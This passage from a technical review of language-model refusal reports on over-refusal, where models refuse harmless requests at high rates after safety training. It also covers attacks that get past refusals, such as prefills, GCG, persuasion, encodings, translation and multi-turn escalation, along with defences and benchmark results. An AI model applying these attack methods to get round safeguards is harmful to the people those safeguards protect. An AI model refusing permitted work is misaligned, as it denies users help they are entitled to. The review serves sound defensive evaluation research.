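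GPT-OSS-20B had this training. On the requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, its average score for harmful help was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for Qwen3-8B and 0.62 to 0.65 for the two DeepSeek models. However, these models differ in many other ways, and GPT-OSS-20B also refused 44.9% of harmless requests in the tests by Ri and colleagues, compared with 6.0% for Qwen3-8B.

*SAVeR²* trains reasoning models with separate rewards for assessing safety in the trace, avoiding harmful content, keeping the trace and answer consistent, and giving useful advice. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this training raised the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak attacks from 53.2% to 98.4%. But the resulting model also refused 47.7% of harmless requests across three test sets, up from 4.7% before training. When the researchers added harmless requests to the training, the safe share fell to 95.6% and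 over-refusal fell to 22.3%, which is still nearly five times the rate before training.

The paper also gives some indication of how much the reasoning contributes. The share of safe answers on WildJailbreak was 98.4% with both rewards, 89.6% without the reward for assessing safety in the trace, and 66.4% without the reward for avoiding harmful content. Directly penalising harmful content therefore seems to have mattered more than rewarding safety reasoning. The comparison may understate the value of reasoning, because an earlier round of training had already taught the model a pattern of safety analysis. In the 671B version, a score for safety reasoning in the trace rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, while the share of safe answers rose only from 94.6% to 98.8%. The original model already gave mostly safe answers, often without good safety reasoning.

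Ri and colleagues tested six training methods on the same four open models and concluded that the methods mostly trade harmful answers for over-refusal. STAR-1 trains on 1,000 examples of reasoning from safety policies, and ThinkSafe trains on safety reasoning that the model wrote itself. RAPO favours traces with an amount of safety analysis that suits the risk. The table gives a selection of their results, with the refusal gap calculated here from the other two columns.

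| Model | Added training | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 30.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | None | 70.6% | 21.2% | 8.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | RAPO | 17.7% | 49.9% | 32.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 26.5% | 44.9% | 28.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ThinkSafe | 18.8% | 52.3% | 28.9 |
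| GPT-OSS-20B | RAPO | 44.0% | 67.5% | −11.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 13.5 |

These results are more favourable to safety-reasoning training than Ri and colleagues' conclusion. RAPO widened the gap by more than 20 points in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, so those models became more selective as well as more cautious. Part of the widening may come from refusing more overall, because a model that refuses almost nothing can't have a large gap. In GPT-OSS-20B, which already had safety-reasoning training, ThinkSafe hardly changed the gap and the other two methods shrank it. After RAPO, that model refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

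There is evidence that thinking weakens refusal and that safety reasoning strengthens it. Both could be true if reasoning mainly amplifies the behavior that training rewarded. Thinking would then make models that learned to reason by solving problems more helpful with any request, and make models that learned to check rules more cautious. The results for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B fit this explanation, but the two models differ in too many ways to confirm it.

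Researchers could directly test whether reasoning about safety improves a model's judgement by training two copies of one model on the same requests and final answers, one with traces that assess safety and one with traces that only plan the answer. They would then measure attack success and over-refusal in both copies, with thinking on and off. If reasoning about safety does improve judgement, turning thinking on should widen the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests in the first copy but not in the second. If both rates rise equally, training on the safety traces has only made the model refuse more.

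## Tests with reworded requests

In a rewording test, the researcher changes the request while trying to keep its harmful intent the same, and the model writes its whole response itself. A prefill test instead keeps the request fixed and changes the start of the response. If a model refuses only the plainest wording of a request, its refusal is shallow by the rewording measure, even if it would hold after a prefill of several hundred tokens.

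### One intent, many wordings

The researcher takes $N$ harmful requests and rewrites each in $S$ styles, such as a question, slang or another language. The model answers every version, and a judge scores the responses. Let $f_{is}$ be 1 if the model fulfils request $i$ in style $s$ and 0 if it refuses, with $s = 0$ for the original wording. The fulfilment rate for a style and its change from the original are

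$$F_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_{is} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_s = F_s - F_0$$

With 20 styles there are 20 such changes, so studies usually condense them into the mean of $F_s$ over all styles or the rate for the worst style, $\max_s F_s$. A stricter summary is the share of requests that the model refuses in every version:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{s=1}^{S} (1 - f_{is})$$

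These summaries can differ widely for the same model. Suppose a model fulfils 5% of requests in each of 20 styles, so its mean and worst-style rates are both 5%. If the results are independent across styles, the model fulfils $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of the requests in at least one style, and $R_{\text{all}}$ is 36%. If the same 5% of requests succeed in every style, $R_{\text{all}}$ is 95%.

The mean is the chance of success for someone who picks a style at random. The worst-style rate applies to someone who knows which style works best on the model and uses it for every request. $R_{\text{all}}$ matters if people keep trying new versions until one works. A style with a net change of zero may still have changed many individual responses. For example, the model may have started to fulfil 40 requests and stopped fulfilling 40 others.

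### The 20 styles of SORRY-Bench

All 440 original requests in SORRY-Bench are phrased as instructions. Xie and colleagues rewrote each one using six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five languages, producing 8,800 more requests. Older collections are much narrower. For example, AdvBench, the source of many of the prefill and probe results, contains only instructions.

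In 2024, they tested eight models on all 20 styles. The table shows the smallest and largest changes in fulfilment across those models, in percentage points.

| Change to the request | Lowest change | Highest change |
|---|---|---|
| Phrased as a question | −13 | +2 |
| Slang | −11 | +12 |
| Misspellings | −2 | +12 |
| Role-play | −4 | +30 |
| Technical vocabulary | +8 | +19 |
| Persuasion (five techniques) | 0 | +67 |
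| Encoding (four kinds) | −68 | +16 |
| Chinese and French | −3 | +15 |
| Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi | −58 | +60 |

Phrasing a request as a question made six of the eight models a little less likely to fulfil it, while using technical vocabulary made all eight more likely to fulfil it. Persuasion had the most consistent large effect, increasing the fulfilment rate in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and persuasion technique. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the original requests and between 82% and 95% of the persuasive versions.

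Changes in percentage points are hard to compare between models with different starting rates. Mistral-7B already fulfilled 67% of the original requests, which left little room for an increase. Persuasion raised that rate by only 5 to 22 points, to 72–89%, but this small increase doesn't show that the model resisted persuasion.

A tester can also change the model's input by accident. When Xie and colleagues left out the chat format's control tokens, the share of original requests that Llama 2 and Gemma models fulfilled rose by 7 to 30 percentage points, while the share for Llama 3 models hardly changed. If a script formats the original requests properly but not the reworded ones, the tester could mistake the effect of the missing tokens for an effect of the rewording.

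### The same styles in 2026

In 2026, Latif and colleagues repeated the test on nine models and on four sizes of Qwen3, each size with thinking on and off, for a total of 17 configurations. They collected one response per version and scored it with the benchmark's judge. The table covers seven of the nine models. The fourth column leaves out encodings and translations and is calculated from the paper's averages for each group of styles.

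| Model | Original requests | Mean of 20 styles | Mean of 11 writing and persuasion styles | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 31.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 21.0% | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1% | 32.8% | 50.8% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 38.0% | 58.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 44.4% | 61.3% | 94.4% |
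| VibeThinker-1.5B | 83.0% | 58.4% | 92.0% | 98.0% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled the fewest original requests of any model in the audit, so a tester who used only plain requests would have ranked it safer than all three commercial models. But under its worst style it fulfilled 91.5%, far more than any of the commercial models. A low fulfilment rate on plain requests is therefore weak evidence of how a small model will respond to other wordings.

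Without thinking, the four Qwen3 models fulfilled 31.3% to 68.8% of the original requests, but 92.6% to 95.3% under their worst styles. With thinking, the worst-style rates were 97.9% to 99.1%. These rates are too high to separate a fairly cautious model from a permissive one. The comparison between the two modes is also uneven, because in the writing and persuasion styles with thinking on, the judge read the reasoning trace as well as the answer.

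A persuasion style raised both Claude models' rates the most, more than doubling them. Some of this increase may come from the benchmark's judge, which flags far more of Claude Opus 4.8's responses than a Haiku judge does. Responses to persuasive requests are also harder to score. Xie and colleagues labelled responses by hand and found that models sometimes answered such requests with a list that looked like help but didn't serve the harmful purpose. Hand-labelling a few hundred of the Claude responses would show how much of the increase is real.

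GPT-5.5 changed least, but its results are the hardest to interpret. On the original requests, it returned nothing in 54 of 440 cases, and the provider blocked another 37. Some of the empty responses may not be refusals. Latif and colleagues limited the output to 1,024 tokens, and hidden reasoning counts towards such a limit on OpenAI's models. Jordan (2026) found in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that GPT-5 mini returned no visible text with limits below 2,048 tokens. If GPT-5.5 sometimes ran out of tokens while reasoning, its fulfilment rates are too low in every style.

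The published rates give only wide bounds on $R_{\text{all}}$. Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 58.5% of requests in its worst style, so the share it refused in every version is at most 41.5%. For GPT-5.5 the upper limit is 73.9%. The lower limit is zero for both, because each remaining request could have been fulfilled in another style. Two models with the same mean and worst-style rates could therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand someone who tries every version.

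### Requests that a model cannot read

VibeThinker-1.5B fulfilled 83.0% of the original requests, and it averaged 87.7% for writing styles and 97.1% for persuasion. It averaged only 25.9% for translations and 6.9% for encodings, probably because it failed to understand many of those requests. These two groups lowered its average over all 20 styles to 58.4%, so the drop from 83.0% does not show that rewording made the model safer.

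Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2024. Mistral-7B fulfilled 67% of the original requests but almost none of the encoded ones. Most of the models answered the encoded requests with nonsense, so the drop is not evidence of greater caution. Only GPT-4o, probably the most capable of the eight models, fulfilled more requests in some encodings. Its rate rose by 12 and 16 percentage points in two of them and fell sharply in the other two.

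The two Claude models fulfilled an average of 0.8% of encoded requests, and Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 1.4%. These scores don't distinguish refusing a request from failing to decode it. The Claude models may well have decoded the requests and refused them, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters, was probably too small to decode them.

Scoring can also hide harmful answers. Latif and colleagues followed the benchmark's procedure and decoded every response to an encoded request before showing it to the judge, whether or not the model had replied in code. Decoding would have turned a harmful answer in plain English into gibberish, which the judge would have scored as a refusal. Latif and colleagues warn that a low measured rate of harmful answers to encoded requests doesn't establish that the model refused them.

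Encoding harmless requests in the same way would show how much the model can read. Suppose a model completes 10% of harmless encoded requests and fulfils 2% of harmful ones. If it can read the same share of both, it fulfils about a fifth of the harmful requests it understands, which is a much worse result than 2%. The result could get even worse as models become better at decoding.

### Other languages

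In 2024 tests, the effect of translating harmful requests depended on how well a model handled the language. For Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat models, the share of requests fulfilled was 20 to 58 points lower in Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi than in English, probably because they could barely converse in those languages. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma models handled the languages better, and their share was 20 to 60 points higher than in English. GPT-4o's share changed by no more than 4 points.

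More recent results suggest that the strongest models are now almost as safe in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, as in high-resource ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats MultiJail, an older multilingual safety test, with 13 models from 2025 and 2026 in ten languages, including low-resource ones such as Javanese. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the unsafe rates in the two groups of languages differed by at most one percentage point.

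*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) still finds a large gap between languages. The models refused harmful requests less often in lower-resource languages but still answered harmless ones, so a general failure to follow instructions doesn't explain the drop. Their activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages tested. This is another case in which a model detects harm without refusing. The results don't contradict *ROK-FORTRESS*, because reading activations requires open weights, and open models may lag behind the commercial ones in refusing consistently across languages.

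But fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful help. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which translates different parts of a request separately, makes this point about its own measurements. A model may give a vague or wrong answer to a translated request, which a refusal judge would count as neither a refusal nor a safe response. One of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, refused 97.4–99.5% of requests across all nine language combinations. The paper also advises testers to report how much text they translated. In its Chinese versions, one part of the request averaged 14.3 characters and another 5.3, so any difference between translating one and the other could come from the amount of Chinese.

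The language of the response can affect scoring too. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Korean responses averaged half the length of English ones, and a judge might rate a shorter answer as less harmful. But the differences between Korean and English remained when the judge gave only a yes-or-no verdict. Latif and colleagues translated responses back into English with a small translation model and used only the first 3,000 characters. The commercial models fulfilled 7–10% of translated requests, well below their rates in English, but errors in this step may explain some of the difference.

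*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on a joint testing exercise in which human annotators made the final judgments. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The size of the gap varied with the type of harm, so a single figure for each language would not show this variation.

### Rewording that changes what is asked

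Rewording a request without changing its meaning is hard. If the original asks for instructions and the new version asks for an explanation, a model can reasonably refuse the first and answer the second. This would look like a shallow refusal on a rewording test, although the model has only distinguished between two different requests.

Jordan tested how rewording affects refusals, using requests from public benchmarks that were benign or controversial rather than plainly harmful. The study sampled each model's response four times and kept the requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. For 265 of these cases, another model rewrote the request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The tested models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests on all four tries.

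Regression to the mean could produce part of such a result. The selection picked out requests that a model had refused at least once, and some of those refusals were bad luck that would not recur even with the original wording. Jordan estimated how many requests this could explain. If a model refused request $i$ in $r_i$ of $n_i$ samples, and every refusal rate was equally plausible beforehand, its true refusal rate $p_i$ follows a beta distribution, and the chance that it answers $k_i$ new samples in a row is

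$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p_i)^{k_i}\right], \qquad p_i \sim \text{Beta}(1 + r_i,\ 1 + n_i - r_i)$$

For four samples followed by four new ones, this gives a chance of 28% for a request refused once, 12% for one refused twice and 4% for one refused three times. Over all 265 cases, the models would be expected to always answer 29 requests, with a 95% range of 20 to 39. They always answered 263, so chance in the selection explains very little of the result. A stricter rule, which counted any disagreement between the two judges against the rewritten request, lowered the count to 257.

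The experiment only partly isolates the effect of the type of answer requested, because a model wrote the new versions and may have made the wording milder in other ways. Jordan notes that the experiment lacks a control that changes the wording but still asks for the same usable thing. Even so, changing the type of answer requested can clearly overwhelm the small effects that many rewording tests are designed to measure.

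The best-known result on tense may have the same problem. In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion asked whether refusal training carries over to requests in the past tense, and Jordan cites their work as evidence that phrasing can affect refusal while the content stays fixed. But a question about the past can ask for a description of events instead of instructions, so a judge would need to check whether the answer would help someone who wanted the instructions. For every style of rewording, the judge should compare the response with the original request, so that a harmless answer to a softened version doesn't count as fulfilment.

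A model may also respond differently to the same words depending on what came before. In Jordan's main experiment, models received 60 requests for a negative opinion about an institution, either on their own or after a more extreme version that the model usually refused. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the requests on their own and 65.8% after the extreme version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Asking an ordinary factual question first lowered the rate for all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. These requests were not harmful, and the increase for Claude Opus 5 disappeared on refusals from public benchmarks. But the effects are large enough that a rewording test should send each version in a new conversation with the same system prompt.

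### Chance and the choice of the worst style

If a researcher tests 20 styles and reports the highest rate, that rate is partly due to luck. If a model's true rate were 5% in every style and the results were independent, the highest of the 20 measured rates would be about 7% with 440 requests per style and about 11% with 50. This bias is negligible compared with an increase from 13.1% to 91.5%. It matters more for GPT-5.5, whose rate rose from 17.0% to 26.1%, because luck alone could add about 3 points.

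Researchers can easily avoid this bias by using half of the requests to find the worst style and reporting its rate on the other half. Latif and colleagues fairly describe their worst-style figures as the highest rates among the styles tested, not as rates to expect in deployment.

Random variation between responses has a similar effect on any count of requests that succeed at least once. If each response has a 5% chance of fulfilling the request, 20 reworded versions produce at least one fulfilment 64% of the time, and so do 20 samples of the original. Before attributing successes to the wording, a researcher needs to sample the original as many times as there are versions.

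Repeated sampling finds failures that a single try would miss. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful responses to fixed prompts at every temperature it tried, and concluded that three samples or fewer can't rule them out. In Larsen's tests of four open models, an average of 7.8% of prompts changed label between runs at temperature 0, and 19.4% at temperature 1. If a test samples only one response per version of a prompt, some apparent effects of wording will be variation between runs.

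Latif and colleagues ran one OLMo 3 model on SORRY-Bench twice with identical settings, and only 63% of the responses were identical, even with greedy decoding. The overall unsafe rates were close, at 3.0% and 3.9%. Chance therefore has little effect on an average over 440 requests, but it can easily change the result for a particular request, so it has more effect on $R_{\text{all}}$.

The wording chosen to represent a style also matters. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) studies over-refusal when a prompt's introduction mentions a legal authority. When the researchers rewrote two of these introductions, matching their length and style, the effect remained but its size varied. With one introduction, Llama's refusals barely changed between the two wordings (11 and 12 out of 200), while those of another model, Apertus, rose from 34 to 57. A study that uses only one wording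 of each request per style could therefore get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong.

### Harmless paraphrases

Models can also be inconsistent on harmless requests, answering one wording and refusing another that means the same. The over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts a model refuses, doesn't show how often this happens. Suppose a test has six versions of each harmless request, and two models each refuse 5% of all versions. The first model is consistent, refusing all six versions of 5% of the requests and answering everything else. The second refuses one version of 30% of the requests. Rephrasing a refused request would usually get an answer from the second model but not from the first.

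Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a test called ParaGuard. They generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from three over-refusal benchmarks. Automatic filters then removed paraphrases that were too far from the original in meaning, too close to it in wording, or outside a set range of risk scores. The result was about 10,000 prompts.

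A "confusion" score compares each prompt that a model refuses with the five most similar prompts that it answered. The score combines differences in the token embeddings (the lists of numbers the model first turns tokens into), in the probabilities the model gives to the tokens, and in how predictable each prompt is to the model overall. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75.

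| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate among refused prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, 499 and 500, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen refuses far more consistently.

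However, the score is a doubtful measure of consistency. It rises with the internal differences between a refused prompt and an answered one, so a model that refused one prompt and answered another that differed by a single word could get a very low score despite the obvious contradiction. The comparison prompts can also come from anywhere in the collection, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. Because each model has its own embeddings and probabilities, the same score may mean different things in two models. Counting the groups of paraphrases in which a model refused some versions and answered others would be simpler and easier to compare.

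The refusal labels are weak too, because they come from phrase matching. Every prompt also came with a safety instruction, so the refusal rates may be higher than users would normally see.

Wording learned in safety training may be one cause of these refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest. They then produced three more versions, each less similar to the original than the last. The table shows the share of these harmless requests that two models refused after training on a mix of harmful and harmless examples.

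| Harmless version | Llama 3, refusals at the start of the response | Llama 2, refusals after a short agreeable opening |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 71.4% | 66.9% |
| Close paraphrase | 70.6% | 66.1% |
| Some details dropped | 64.3% | 62.3% |
| General topic only | 45.4% | 31.7% |

Before this training, the same Llama 3 model, which had been altered to refuse very little, refused only 2–4% of these requests. Xue and colleagues argue that training links refusal to everything in a harmful request, including ordinary phrases and innocent activities. Activations support this argument, because the harmless requests that a trained model refused were closer to these innocent parts of harmful requests than the ones it answered were.

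A close paraphrase barely changed the refusal rate, so the models had not just memorised exact sentences. The rate fell more when the new version left out several details, which also changed what the request was about. The experiment shows that over-refusal decreases as requests become less similar to the training requests, but it can't separate the effect of different wording from the effect of different meaning. Technical vocabulary may make harmful requests more successful for a similar reason, because it replaces familiar words that the model has learned to associate with refusal.

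## Training and decoding experiments that try to deepen refusal

Most aligned models in the prefill tests had shallow refusals, and many models also fulfil reworded requests. These results don't show that shallow refusals make models vulnerable. To find out, researchers have to make refusals deeper and see which attacks stop working. Since 2024, several groups have tried this by changing the training examples, the training objective or how the software runs the model.

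### Recovery examples

The simplest approach is to supply the examples that safety data usually lack. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests with a harmful answer to each, cut the answer at a random point up to 100 tokens in, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to continue with a refusal. Half of the time they left out the harmful text, so the model also practised ordinary refusals. They mixed in harmless requests paired with the original model's own answers, to keep its other behaviour the same. The training minimises

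$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

where $r$ is the refusal, $h_{\leq k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, $(x', y')$ is a harmless request with its answer, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The harmful tokens don't count towards the loss, so the model learns to leave a harmful answer but not to write one.

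After this training, the model fulfilled 2.8% of harmful requests with a 5-token prefill, down from 42.1%, and 4.5% with a 40-token prefill, down from 57.0%. Every prefill in the test was shorter than the longest harmful beginnings in the training data. The model therefore learned what the examples taught, but the test doesn't show whether it would recover from prefills longer than those it was trained on.

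Gains on other tests were mostly smaller. Under varied sampling settings, the share of HEx-PHI requests that led to a harmful response fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench but only by half on HEx-PHI. Both attacks mainly target the refusal opening, so neither tests ordinary rewording well.

The model lost little usefulness. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, this test would not detect most refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

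### Depth or extra safety data

Any additional safety training might make a model harder to attack, so a fair comparison needs a second model trained on the same requests and refusals without the harmful beginnings. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind *SORRY-Bench*, made this comparison with four open models in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate after training on ordinary refusals, followed by the rate when the training also included recovery examples.

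| Model | Prefill | GCG | Human-written disguises | Requests hidden in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82.7% → 3.0% | 62% → 50% | 3.0% → 4.5% | 58.8% → 46.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 64.5% → 0.2% | 42% → 20% | 1.0% → 2.5% | 0.4% → 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% → 0.6% | 78% → 40% | 17.7% → 10.1% | 77.5% → 92.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 10.0% → 0.2% | 40% → 2% | 3.5% → 2.5% | 73.9% → 73.9% |

Training on recovery examples clearly caused the resistance to prefills. Additional ordinary safety training, by contrast, raised the success rate of prefill attacks on Llama-2-7B from 30.1% to 64.5%. GCG also succeeded less often on all four models after they were trained on recovery examples, although the drop for Llama-3-8B could be chance because this test used only 100 requests.

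The last two columns show no consistent benefit. Most of the models already refused nearly all the human-written disguises, so they had little room to improve. The code test left plenty of room, but Gemma-7B didn't improve at all and Mistral-7B got worse. Deeper refusal therefore makes models more robust, but mainly against attacks that target the start of the response.

### How far recovery training reaches

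A year after Qi and colleagues' paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had received this training, using much longer harmful prefills. After a 500-token prefill, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the collection of requests, compared with about 0–1% for the original model. The usual recipe trains on harmful beginnings of at most 100 tokens, so the model had learned to refuse at unfamiliar depths, though not reliably. This is a better result than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they describe an arms race in which training only pushes the point of failure deeper.

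Zhang and colleagues scored responses by searching for stock refusal phrases. Recovery examples teach a model to write these phrases, so the scoring may overstate how well the trained model refuses.

Lyu and colleagues saw a similar decline in refusal over shorter distances. After they trained with 50-token harmful beginnings, prefill attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time at 25 tokens, 9.0% at 50 and 20.9% at 100.

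The effect of recovery training also fades quickly with further fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. After 50 training steps, its refusal rate at a prefill depth of 100 tokens had fallen from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their own recovery-trained model withstood harmless fine-tuning better than the original. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning first removes a model's ability to stop midway through a harmful answer but leaves its tendency to open with a refusal. Ordinary training answers continue to the end without reversing course, so fine-tuning on them trains a model to continue whatever it has begun.

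### Protecting the first five tokens

If the opening carries most of the protection, then holding it in place during fine-tuning should preserve safety. Qi and colleagues tested this with a training objective that limits how far each token's probability can move from the aligned model's. The objective multiplies the usual training signal at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

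The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely, and it shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as it was, the weight falls to 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at positions two to five and 0.89 at later positions.

Standard fine-tuning on SAMSum, a collection of harmless dialogue summaries, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 3.2%. Summary quality was nearly the same, with scores of 51.7 for standard fine-tuning and 50.1 for the constrained version. After fine-tuning on a set of database queries, the harmful share was 15.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it. The constraint also made it harder to remove refusals deliberately.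 After training on 100 harmful examples, the harmful share was 4.6% instead of 88.9%.

On school maths problems, Llama-2's score rose from 25.5% to 41.7% with standard fine-tuning but only to 37.4% with the constraint, a gain about a quarter smaller. The constraint did not lower Gemma's score on the same problems. But standard fine-tuning on harmless data had barely affected Gemma's safety, so the evidence that the constraint protects safety in that setting comes only from Llama-2.

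This experiment is good evidence that the first few tokens matter, but the method preserves a shallow refusal rather than deepening it. The later positions remain almost free to change. The shares of harmful answers come from tests without a prefill, so a model could pass them and still continue any harmful answer that someone started for it. The constraint also works only if the company running the fine-tuning service enforces it, because anyone with the weights can train without it.

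### Re-inserting the assistant header

Zhang and colleagues use the model's existing ability to refuse, without changing its weights. At regular intervals during a response, the software copies the text so far and adds an assistant header to the copy, as if the model were about to start a new turn. In the "rethinking" version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the header. If they contain a refusal, the software shows it and ends the response. Otherwise, it discards them and the original response continues. In the probe version, a classifier uses the activations at the header to detect harm and stops the response if it finds any, so the model doesn't have to write any extra tokens.

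| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Harmful requests stopped after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Header with rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header with probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

How well rethinking works depends on how well the model refuses in general. It worked poorly on a DeepSeek reasoning model, where the probe still stopped nearly everything, but rethinking brought Claude Sonnet 4 back above 95% after a 500-token prefill. A simpler defence asks the model whether its last response was harmful. On Gemma, this scored 95.0–99.2%, better than rethinking, but it flagged 20.6% of the XSTest requests.

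The last column makes the header methods look better than they are. Neither method can undo a refusal that the model writes by itself, so Gemma with the probe would still have its original refusal rate of 14.0%, plus at most 0.4 percentage points. With rethinking, the total could be between 14.0% and 20.2%.

The probe's results on prefills may also slightly overstate how well it works. According to the paper's appendix, the probe's harmful training text and the test prefills both came from a GPT model that no longer refused, so the probe could have learned to detect that model's style as well as harmful content. But style can't be the main explanation, because the probe also worked when attacks on the request led Gemma and Llama-2 to write the harmful answers themselves. On Gemma, it cut the average success rate of four such attacks from over 50% to 2%.

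Header re-insertion leaves the model's tendency to continue a harmful answer unchanged, but returns the model to the kind of position where its shallow refusal works. If the software checks often enough, shallow refusal can protect users about as well as deep refusal. Some harmful text can still get through between checks, and people who run an open model themselves can switch the checks off. Each probe check adds a small delay, about 25 milliseconds on a response of 10,000 tokens, compared with nearly 500 for a separate safety model.

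### Penalising harmful answers

Several methods add a direct penalty on what the model should not write. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combine recovery examples with a penalty that lowers the probability of known harmful answers. (This is a different group from the one that studied harmfulness and refusal directions.) Their full method, W-DOOR, also gives extra weight to the refusal tokens that matter most:

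$$\log \omega_t = \frac{\log s_t - \log b_t}{\tau}$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the weight of the token at position $t$, $b_t$ is the probability the starting model assigns it, and $s_t$ is the probability an ideally safe model would assign it. In practice, a model trained with DPO is used in place of the ideally safe one. With $\tau = 5$, a token gets twice the weight if the safer model assigns it 32 times the probability that the starting model does. High weights tend to fall on words such as "cannot", where the response turns from harmful text to refusal.

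The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. Representation rerouting is an older defence that disrupts the activations accompanying harmful output. In the multi-turn test, the conversation starts harmlessly and moves towards the harmful request.

| Version | Prefill | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
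| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

W-DOOR improves on recovery examples in every column, though recovery examples alone account for most of the gain on prefills. In Zhao and colleagues' table, representation rerouting was by far the weakest of the three defences against prefills and the strongest against everything else. This contradicts their conclusion that prefill results are a reliable guide to overall robustness. Representation rerouting can also make a model write gibberish, which a judge would rightly count as unhelpful but few developers would want.

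Results are even harder to compare across papers. Xie and colleagues found that prefill attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time against the same defence on the same base model, Llama-3-8B. The prefills, the judge or the training details must have differed greatly.

Bach and colleagues apply a penalty while the model is writing. Their contrastive decoding runs the base model alongside the aligned one and looks for tokens that the base model favours. It subtracts from each such token's score an amount proportional to the difference between the two models:

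$$z'_v = z_v^{\text{aligned}} - \alpha\left(z_v^{\text{base}} - z_v^{\text{aligned}}\right)$$

If the base model scores a token 2 points higher and $\alpha$ is 1, that token's odds against an unpenalised token fall by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. On Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty cut the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most general benchmark scores changed by about a point, but ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

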